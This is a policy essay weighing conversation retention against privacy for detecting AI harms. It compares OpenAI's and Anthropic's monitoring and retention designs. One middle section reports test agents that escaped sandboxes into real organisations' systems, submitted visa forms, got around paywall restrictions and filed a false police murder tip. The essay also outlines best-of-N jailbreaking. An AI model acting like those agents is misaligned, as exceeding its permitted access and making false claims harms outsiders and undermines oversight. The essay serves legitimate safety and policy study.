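# Recording AI harms for oversight without keeping users' conversations

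## What oversight needs from a record of AI harm

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting information about an AI system once people are using it. AI companies and regulators need it because tests before release mostly cover failures that somebody thought of in advance, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The best evidence of what a chatbot did to somebody is the conversation itself, but people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Keeping every conversation for safety would create an archive that many users would never have agreed to, but a company that keeps no records at all may not find out that its product is hurting people.

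Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the new version agrees with people slightly more than the old one did. Ten million people use it each month, and nearly all of them like the change or don't notice it. But a few have begun to believe that they have discovered a new physics, or that the chatbot is conscious. The old version raised doubts about these ideas, but the new one responds enthusiastically. The number of users who slide into a serious delusion each month rises from about 10 in a million to 30 in a million, or from 100 people to 300. They are scattered around the world, and most of them tell nobody.

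The numbers are made up, but the delusions are real. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 people. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

Staff at the company would need to see that something changed on the Monday, then read enough of the model's output to work out what it was. They are better placed to do this than anyone else, but their view is limited when the chatbot runs inside another firm's app, because that firm deals with the users and the model company only processes the text. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that users and app developers often expect privacy from whoever hosts the model.

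A regulator could do without the text of conversations at first. It would need figures that mean the same thing at every company, and the power to ask for more when a figure looks bad. Comparable figures are some way off. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

Outside researchers have the least information. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relies on 185 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had contributed to harming someone's mental health, because no surveillance data existed. The accounts are self-selected, and the study does not try to estimate how common such harm is or determine whether the chatbots caused it.

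### Four kinds of data

Content is the text, images and files from both sides of a conversation. Metadata describes the exchange without quoting it, such as the time, the account and the model version. Derived data, such as a score or an alert, comes from running a program over the content. Aggregates are statistics covering many people, such as the number of conversations in March or the share about health.

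The distinction between metadata and content can be unclear in practice. OpenAI's developer documentation classes classifier outputs as metadata, which stretches the term. Unlike a timestamp, a high score for suicidal intent is a conclusion about what the user wrote, and leaking it could do more damage than leaking most of the conversation.

Studies suffer without ordinary metadata, such as which model a person used. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, the researchers could not identify the model for nine of the 19 people. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and some were with the newer GPT-5, but there was too little data to tell whether the two behaved differently. So even with about 391,000 messages, the researchers could not answer the question that matters most in the invented case, which is whether the new version caused the harm.

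Derived data includes the scores from safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that reads part of a conversation and scores how strongly it resembles a category of harmful content, for example from 0 to 1. The provider sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. Providers use several layers of these checks. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that recheck whatever the filters flagged, and periodic bulk checks of logs.

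In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used 47,062 synthetic AI responses to develop detectors for eight AI behaviours that raise the risk of psychological harm. The detectors use only the model's side of the conversation. They do not try to detect the harm itself, which may emerge over repeated interactions and depends heavily on who the user is.

A lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, and when the harm is rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than people expect. Suppose that 100 in every million conversations feed a delusion before the update, and 300 after it. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, while at a high threshold it catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

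| Threshold | Real cases caught, before and after | False alarms | All alerts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90, then 270 | about 10,000 | about 10,090, then 10,270 |
| High | 50, then 150 | about 500 | about 550, then 650 |

Chance alone moves a count of 10,000 alerts by roughly 100 in either direction, so 180 extra alerts at the low threshold could be noise. At the high threshold, chance moves a count of 550 by only about 23, so 100 extra alerts stand out. The high threshold is therefore better for detecting the bad update, but worse for helping victims because it misses half of them. This comparison assumes that the rate of false alarms stays the same, and an update can easily change it because the classifier is then reading answers in a different style. Storing the scores, rather than only the alerts produced at one threshold, lets a company apply either threshold later.

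### Harm, incident and near miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines harm as damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A delusion presumably counts as damage to health, though the OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that psychological harms are not easy to quantify.

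Definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, as does the European Union AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports, includes them too. The broader definition is better for detection, since a near miss can expose a fault before it causes harm. Other high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

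In the invented case, a user tells the chatbot that they no longer need their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them. If the user's sister steps in, that is a near miss. If the user stops taking the medication and ends up in hospital, it is a harm. The over-agreeable model is what Wei and Heim call a hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether 300 people hurt by one such fault count as one incident or 300. Counting them as one might be enough for a lab deciding whether to withdraw an update, but calculating a rate requires counting all 300.

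Another problem is that the provider's own record will rarely contain the harm, because events like a hospital admission or a lost job happen elsewhere. A log records how the model behaved and some signs of the user's state. A relative can report the outcome, but often little of what the model wrote.

### What detection needs

Oversight needs a count of harms, or of a proxy for them. That count probably has to come from both automated alerts and people's reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which should be easier for a machine to detect than a slow change in somebody's beliefs.

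A count means little without a denominator, the amount of use behind it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that get mixed up in any raw total of incidents: how often harm really happens for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report it. Roughly:

reports received = harms per user × number of users × share of harms reported

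Suppose people report 5% of the harms in the invented case. Reports then rise from 5 a month to 15 after the update. They would rise by the same amount if the old version had tripled its users, or if a newspaper story had raised the share of harms reported from 5% to 15%. Only the rise caused by the update calls for withdrawing the model.

Good denominators are scarce outside the companies. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could use the autonomous miles that firms report to the state of California. For deepfakes, they had to rely on the number of stars given to eight popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted by half every 24 months. AI providers have far better data on their own usage. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask them for the size of the user base, the total volume of use, and breakdowns by sector, region and purpose.

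Oversight also needs a comparison group. A rate of 30 cases per million is alarming if it used to be 10, but unremarkable if it has always been 30. People also developed delusions long before chatbots existed, so some cases would turn up among the users of any product. The natural comparison is with the previous version. Comparing with users who have not yet received the update is better, because news coverage and the season affect both groups alike. Both comparisons require the record to include the model version for every event.

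Detection also needs a way to link events that belong to one user or account. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* had 4,761 conversations between them, about 250 each, and half of the conversations ran to 14 messages or fewer. A system that examined each conversation separately would process thousands of short chats, many of which might look harmless on their own. It would also count one very talkative person as hundreds of cases. Public databases have a similar problem with press coverage. The 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed had produced 565 reports. A random code that stays the same for each account would be enough to link events without a name, though it would also let somebody piece together one person's history.

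Last, somebody has to be able to follow up by asking the person who reported the harm what happened, consulting a doctor, or getting the conversation with the user's consent. Without follow-up, overseers can't tell whether a suspicious number reflects real harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says an incident report should contain the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. Much of that is unlikely to be in a provider's logs and has to come from a person.

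### Detecting, investigating and intervening

People who disagree about monitoring often have different purposes in mind. Detecting a pattern requires a little data about each of many users, who can remain anonymous. Investigating a case requires detailed data about a few users: the conversation, the settings in force, which safeguards were on, and what the company had changed that week. Intervening to help a particular person must happen during the conversation.

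*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, recommends that companies work with clinicians to study delusional conversations, so that systems can recognise a dangerous trajectory and steer the user away. It also recommends giving users and families a way to report harm. Steering can rely on a classifier that runs as the user types, and need not leave a lasting record. Even a complete archive of past conversations doesn't help someone who is in trouble now. The dispute over what to keep is mainly about detection and investigation, which need different records, since the scores and counts that may be enough to reveal a pattern often don't help explain it.

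### What providers keep today

As of late 2026, the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, treat consumer chats differently from the API, the channel through which other businesses build a model into their own products. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out the rules for consumers, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business customers.

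| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires | No separate period given |
| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
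| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, in the same logs |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about API data retention. The newer one, *API and data retention*, says conversation content "is not retained by default", except with certain advanced models, so 30 days is best read as an upper limit.

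With the provider's approval, some business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic does not offer ZDR on consumer plans. ZDR has some exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can still have the results for a conversation when it no longer has the conversation itself.

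These rules fit the invented case badly. Anthropic's long retention periods apply when its systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, and a user whose chatbot has persuaded them that they have solved faster-than-light travel has probably not violated it. An ordinary consumer account keeps the conversation until the user deletes it, but if the chatbot is an app built on the API, the model company's copy may be deleted within a month. The self-driving incidents in Abraham and colleagues took 170 days on average to be reported, and there is no obvious reason to expect a slow psychological harm to be reported sooner.

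### Four positions on what to keep

Proposals for a better record come in four kinds, which can be combined. The first is to keep whole conversations for a limited time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy does this by default for 30 days with the company's most capable systems. The second is to keep alerts without text and leave the conversations with the customer. This is the idea behind Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The third is to keep only aggregate summaries, similar to the statistics that Stein and colleagues want governments to request. The fourth is to collect reports from the people harmed, their families and their doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration has long done this for drugs and medical devices in its FAERS and MAUDE databases, and *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests doing it through Yellow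 Card, the British scheme for reporting the side effects of medicines.

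## The case for keeping conversations for a limited time

The best argument for keeping conversations is that nobody knows in advance what they will need to look for. A classifier scores only what its designers had in mind when they built it. If a new kind of harm is discovered in October, a company can search September's conversations for it only if it kept the conversations themselves and not just their scores. A more practical argument is that some misuse looks innocent in any single exchange and shows up only when somebody compares many exchanges.

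### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic relies mainly on the practical argument. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Each failure looks like an ordinary refusal, which plenty of innocent people trigger, but 300 near-copies in one afternoon look very different from innocent use.

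Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to spot. An intruder might use one account to ask what software a hospital is likely to run, a second to ask about an old flaw in that software, and a third to get help tidying up a script. A hospital's own technician might send any of these requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over sessions and accounts. Stolen logins are a related problem, since the thief's requests come from a trusted customer's account and only a change in behaviour reveals the theft.

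Although OpenAI disagrees about retention, it also finds that risks often emerge over time rather than in one prompt and response, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It disputes only that it needs access to customers' data to see them.

So both companies think some record has to outlast the individual request, but that doesn't mean it has to be the text. A count of refusals per account would expose most best-of-N attacks, and a stolen login might show up in the times and places of use. The hospital case is the better argument for keeping text, because its three requests might not trigger any alerts to count. A program could store a short summary of each request instead, but its designer would have to guess which details will matter later.

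### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

Anthropic's rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires prompts and outputs from the models it covers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including the clouds run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It first covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly on hacking and biology, and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic has since added their successors, most recently the 5.2 versions in November.

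The rule changed nothing for most people, because Anthropic already kept consumer chats and ordinary business customers already had retention switched on. It was aimed at organisations with zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out in June that the rule overrode agreements these organisations had already negotiated. They could keep zero retention for older models, but had to turn retention on wherever they used the new ones.

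In return, Anthropic limits who can read the text, and by default none of its staff can. Automated systems check the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, through a controlled route, for example when those systems have flagged something. A tamper-proof log records each time a reviewer uses this access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

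These are sensible protections against a curious employee. They do less to reassure a customer who worries about Anthropic's future decisions, because Anthropic sets the conditions for access.

Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days, except those that its safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. The page on retention practices gives the period as 30 days, but Anthropic's list of covered models gives it as "at least 30 days" and describes the first exception as a safety investigation. Thirty days is therefore the normal period rather than the maximum, and a court order could extend it.

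### The cost to regulated customers

Anthropic discussed the retention rule with more than 100 customers and found that they generally understood its value for safety, but that many, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that came with it.

Some of the customers' reasons were mundane. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Other reasons concerned who reads the conversations. Rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and the customers already have staff with the training and clearance to handle them. If a reviewer at Anthropic opened a flagged conversation between a law firm and the model, the firm might have a problem no matter how careful the reviewer was.

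At the start of September, Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until that system is ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic backed away from the requirement after pushback from enterprises.

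Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default, so "drops" is too strong. The zero-retention option covers the Fable models for a limited time, mainly for businesses' internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

The new storage system changes only who holds the text. Automated systems will still analyse a rolling window of traffic, so the argument for retention still stands. The temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier argument that discarding text at once is not sufficient for its most capable models, because the company then allowed some customers to do this with those same models. A known bank running an internal tool may be a low risk, and classifiers still check requests as they arrive.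 But Anthropic has also seen thieves use credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and a thief who got into one of these accounts would be working where Anthropic keeps the least data. Money presumably played a part too, since Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS, which cites CNBC.

### What Anthropic found in its stored test runs

The most convincing evidence that old text is useful comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. In response, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents and, as Android Authority reported, found three going back to April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet,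 and it gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed at the time.

This first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

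Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic was able to improve on its incomplete July answer by September because it still had the text. The method also shows that an archive can be searched without people reading most of it.

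Two more discoveries became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and does not name the organisations.

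Others have supplied some of the names. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

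The other case was a false murder tip. Anthropic had set a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes instructions that barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or doing anything to "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. Late on 18 July, Claude reached the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

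The police system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide detective received it. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic discovered the false tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had a copy, but it looked like a message from a member of the public, and they did not know it was false until Anthropic told them. A classifier might have passed it too, because the words themselves are harmless. Recognizing the problem required a record of the whole run, which showed that a model had written the tip and that the page it had just read contained no matching description.

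### What the incidents mean for customers' data

In nearly every case, 30 days would have been too short.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Would text kept for 30 days have survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | No |
| Three other intrusions | From April | Late July | Not for the oldest |
| First visa application | May | Late September | No |
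| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | Only for any sent late in the month |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | No |

A 30-day retention period for the police tip would have ended on 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it. Anthropic's customer rule would not have applied anyway, because it does not cover Haiku 4.5. If a customer with zero retention had been running the model, Anthropic would normally have had no text to search.

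But these records came from a company testing its own product, with no customers involved, so keeping them exposes few private conversations, if any. A lab can hold such logs for years, and after 2026 it is hard to see why it wouldn't. The case for keeping customers' conversations is weaker because doing so compromises their privacy.

The tests also leave it unclear how often customers' agents do such things. The four intrusions happened without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, and few customers would send an agent to random web pages and tell it to find something to do. A customer may also notice what its agent has done, or have its own logs. The incidents do show that a model can act on outsiders without the operator or the outsiders noticing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in its internal evaluations until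 it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Customers who bought an agent to use the web can't turn off its internet access.

### Making preservation a duty

Anthropic could search these logs because it had chosen to keep them. In September 2026, GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief recommends that policymakers specify what data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve, which would leave less to developers' choice. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which is when all the events in the table took place.

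It also proposes more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell which AI system was behind an action. That might have helped in Philadelphia. If the form had carried a mark identifying the sender as Anthropic's model, the police could have contacted the company in July, without anyone searching old logs.

The brief, prompted by agents breaking into companies, is about why AI systems misbehave and how investigators can find out. For that purpose, a regulator could reasonably start by requiring long retention of test logs and records of agents' actions, but not of a user's conversation about their marriage.

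A duty to preserve records would not by itself let outsiders see them. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not released the logs of the incidents disclosed in July. The office also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, a question Anthropic could answer properly only with a year of logs.

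### Slow harms and the 30-day limit

Anthropic designed its 30-day rule to catch attackers. That may be long enough for many of them, though a patient spy could take longer. Whether it is long enough to investigate harm to users depends on whether the fault is still happening when somebody starts to look.

If the delay is longer than the retention period, the record of a one-off event like the police tip is lost. A continuing fault still produces recent examples, but the company can no longer compare them with earlier conversations. Suppose the over-agreeable chatbot from the first section goes live on 1 March, and a psychiatrist contacts the company on 10 April about a patient who believes they have discovered a new physics. With 30-day retention, the company can read conversations from 11 March onwards, and it will find the new version encouraging strange theories. It will no longer have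 February's conversations, in which the old version raised doubts, or the patient's conversations from the new version's first ten days, when the belief may have taken hold. Stored scores could still show that something changed at the start of March.

A longer window would help, but it might have to be much longer. Keeping conversations for 170 days, the average delay in reports of self-driving incidents, would mean holding nearly six times as much text, almost all of it from people who had not been harmed.

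Keeping a random sample of conversations for longer works badly for rare harms. A sample of one in a thousand of the invented chatbot's users would contain 10,000 people and, on average, 0.3 of the 300 monthly victims. It would give a good record of how the old version normally talked, which has some value, but it would probably not include a single case of the harm.

It would be more useful to pause deletion when there is a reason to. Anthropic already makes this exception for conversations its own systems flag. A report from a user, a relative or a doctor could also pause deletion of whatever text remains on that account while somebody asks the user for permission to read it. For the psychiatrist's patient, this would save the last 30 days of conversations but nothing earlier. The loss would be greatest in apps built on the API, where conversations aren't kept as long as consumer chats.

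## The case for keeping alerts and leaving conversations with the customer

When an AI company suspects that somebody is using a business customer's account to plan a cyberattack, it can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. It doesn't obviously need the conversation for any of these, but the customer needs it to find out what happened and is often better placed to do so. If somebody at a bank asks for help breaking into a payment server, the bank can find out with one phone call whether it hired that person to test its defences, which a reviewer at the AI company might not be able to tell from the text.

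This suggests that the customer should keep the conversations and the provider should keep only the alerts. In August 2026 Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said roughly this in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026): Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to leave the case with the customer and keep only the alert. A week later Anthropic announced a design much like OpenAI's.

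According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses had already declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day rule, which was meant to make the model safer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, also declined because it would have had to expose its private questions, so the public lost an independent measurement of the model.

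### How Private Safety Processing works

Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's safety systems check each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August 2026, adds a check across related interactions.

Suppose a thief steals a login from an insurance company and uses it to prepare an attack over several weeks. According to OpenAI's description, each request goes to the model as usual, and the existing classifiers don't flag it. The prompts and responses go into storage that the insurer controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse the requests together and eventually flag the combination as a possible attack. The insurer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high", and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the conversation, even after it is flagged.

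The insurer investigates using its own logs. If it thinks the alert was wrong, or wants help with real abuse, it can send OpenAI the relevant text. In the announcement, OpenAI set no deadline for deciding an appeal and named no outside body to hear one.

OpenAI also said it was developing a version in which the text sits on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software would still have to read the text to find a pattern. OpenAI's existing key management service for businesses shows how this could work. The customer's master key always stays outside OpenAI's systems, and the customer gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. If Private Safety Processing works the same way, a customer could cut off access by withdrawing the permission, but until then OpenAI's software could read everything. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention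 Policies* likewise treats a promise that employees can't see the data as weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation, *Your data*, now refers to a white paper and a setup guide. To use ZDR with Private Safety Processing, a customer must set up storage it controls and meet further technical requirements. Keeping the text on OpenAI's servers is a separate arrangement and, as in the preview, doesn't count as ZDR.

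### When OpenAI can withdraw zero retention

That separate arrangement is Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. For at least one part of the API, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. In the August preview, OpenAI promised that customers would control the encryption keys, but the documentation doesn't specify who holds them.

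OpenAI can go further and impose Safety Retention on a customer, again with advance written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content.

| Arrangement | Where the text goes | When OpenAI's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | When the customer shares it |
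| Private Retention | Encrypted logs that OpenAI manages | When the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps flagged content | When classifiers flag it |

Suspected child sexual abuse images are an exception to the first two. OpenAI runs a classifier on images and files when a customer submits them, and keeps any image the classifier flags as possible abuse material for manual review. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material. This narrow exception covers the image but not the conversation around it. It could be a model for other harms that a person has to review before anyone acts, although few harms can be identified from a single file.

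### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) divides the work in nearly the same way. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the plan the day after OpenAI detailed its own. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

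The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs. Automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for stolen or leaked credentials. The alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic still thinks human review is worthwhile because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but it accepted the customers' argument that their own staff should do the reviewing.

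Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that when the system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into the software it already uses for security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation itself. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

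Pogorelec also describes the kind of attack that requires the wider view. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The monitoring may also catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. This arrangement may reassure a bank that already trusts Amazon, but it complicates counting problems with one version of Claude, because Anthropic makes the model, Amazon runs the detection and the bank holds the text.

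### What each company still keeps

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. It must also know which account an alert belongs to in order to enforce its rules. ZDR removes the customer's content from OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, but apparently not the classifier outputs, which OpenAI treats as metadata. OpenAI also collects account, billing and usage data, which could be used to calculate how often alerts occur relative to usage. Its machines may hold an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations on a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. OpenAI also keeps any suspected abuse images.

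Under EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the text once it has moved to the customer's storage, according to Pogorelec. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps classifier results and some content. When the company announced EFS, it didn't say whether these exceptions carry over, or whether it gets its own copy of each alert. OpenAI can add up alerts from all its customers and notice when a category doubles within days. If Anthropic's alerts went only to customers, nobody could notice such a rise across customers, because each bank would see only its own two or three alerts.

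### Alerts that the provider can't check

A provider that can't read flagged conversations can't tell how many of its alerts are right. In the invented case from the first section, the classifier with the high threshold raised 550 alerts per million conversations before the update and 650 after it. A reviewer with access to the text could read 200 flagged conversations from each period and would find about 18 real cases in the first batch and about 46 in the second, which would clearly show that the update had done harm. If the update had instead only changed the chatbot's style and set off 100 more false alarms, the reviewer would find about 15 real cases in the second batch. Without the text, the provider couldn't distinguish these two situations, because alerts rise from 550 to 650 in both.

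Customers could solve much of this by sending back a verdict on each alert, such as "confirmed", "false alarm" or "unclear". That would reveal very little about the conversation. OpenAI lets customers share information if they want to, but neither company's announcement includes a verdict on every alert. The verdicts would also be inconsistent, because a bank's security team and a two-person start-up won't apply the same standard or spend the same time on each alert.

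A second model could do the checking instead. It could reread each flagged conversation in the customer's storage, more slowly than the first classifier, and return a one-word verdict. Anthropic used Claude in a similar way to review millions of its own test transcripts. Two models from the same company may share blind spots, though, so someone would still need to compare their verdicts with a person's occasionally.

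False alarms also burden customers. If OpenAI restricts a vaccine laboratory's account after a biology alert, the laboratory may have to prove its innocence by handing over the research it chose zero retention to protect. Because the laboratory selects what to send, OpenAI can't be sure it has seen the most concerning material.

### When the customer is the problem

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A company wants to know if somebody has stolen its login or if an employee is misusing the model. It works much less well when the company itself is doing something wrong or its product is hurting people, because the alert then goes to the party that has the most to lose from a proper investigation and also controls the logs.

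OpenAI's design partly addresses this. OpenAI receives its own alert, which the customer can't suppress, and can close the account without reading anything. It can also move a customer it suspects to Safety Retention and start reading flagged content. But it has to tell the customer in writing first, and a serious criminal would presumably leave after getting the notice. The documentation describes what OpenAI may retain after the move, but it doesn't describe a power to demand what the customer stored earlier.

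A provider could make tampering easier to detect by keeping a hash of each conversation, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anyone changed a word, the text would no longer match the hash. A customer could still delete the log, but couldn't pass off an edited version as the original. Neither company has announced such a measure.

The most awkward case is a business with no bad intentions whose chatbot is feeding its users' delusions. Its logs might become evidence in a lawsuit, so it has little reason to volunteer them. The business might not get an alert either, since the harms Anthropic lists for EFS are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. An alert system can be very good at catching spies but have no category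 for the harm in the invented case.

Attacks spread over several customers are also hard to detect. In the hospital example from the previous section, three innocent-looking requests came from three accounts. If those accounts belong to three companies, each with its own storage and keys, the system has to compare text across all three to detect the attack. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but its announcement doesn't specify whether the analysis would combine data from different customers. Customers that bought zero retention might object to that.

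### Regulators and courts

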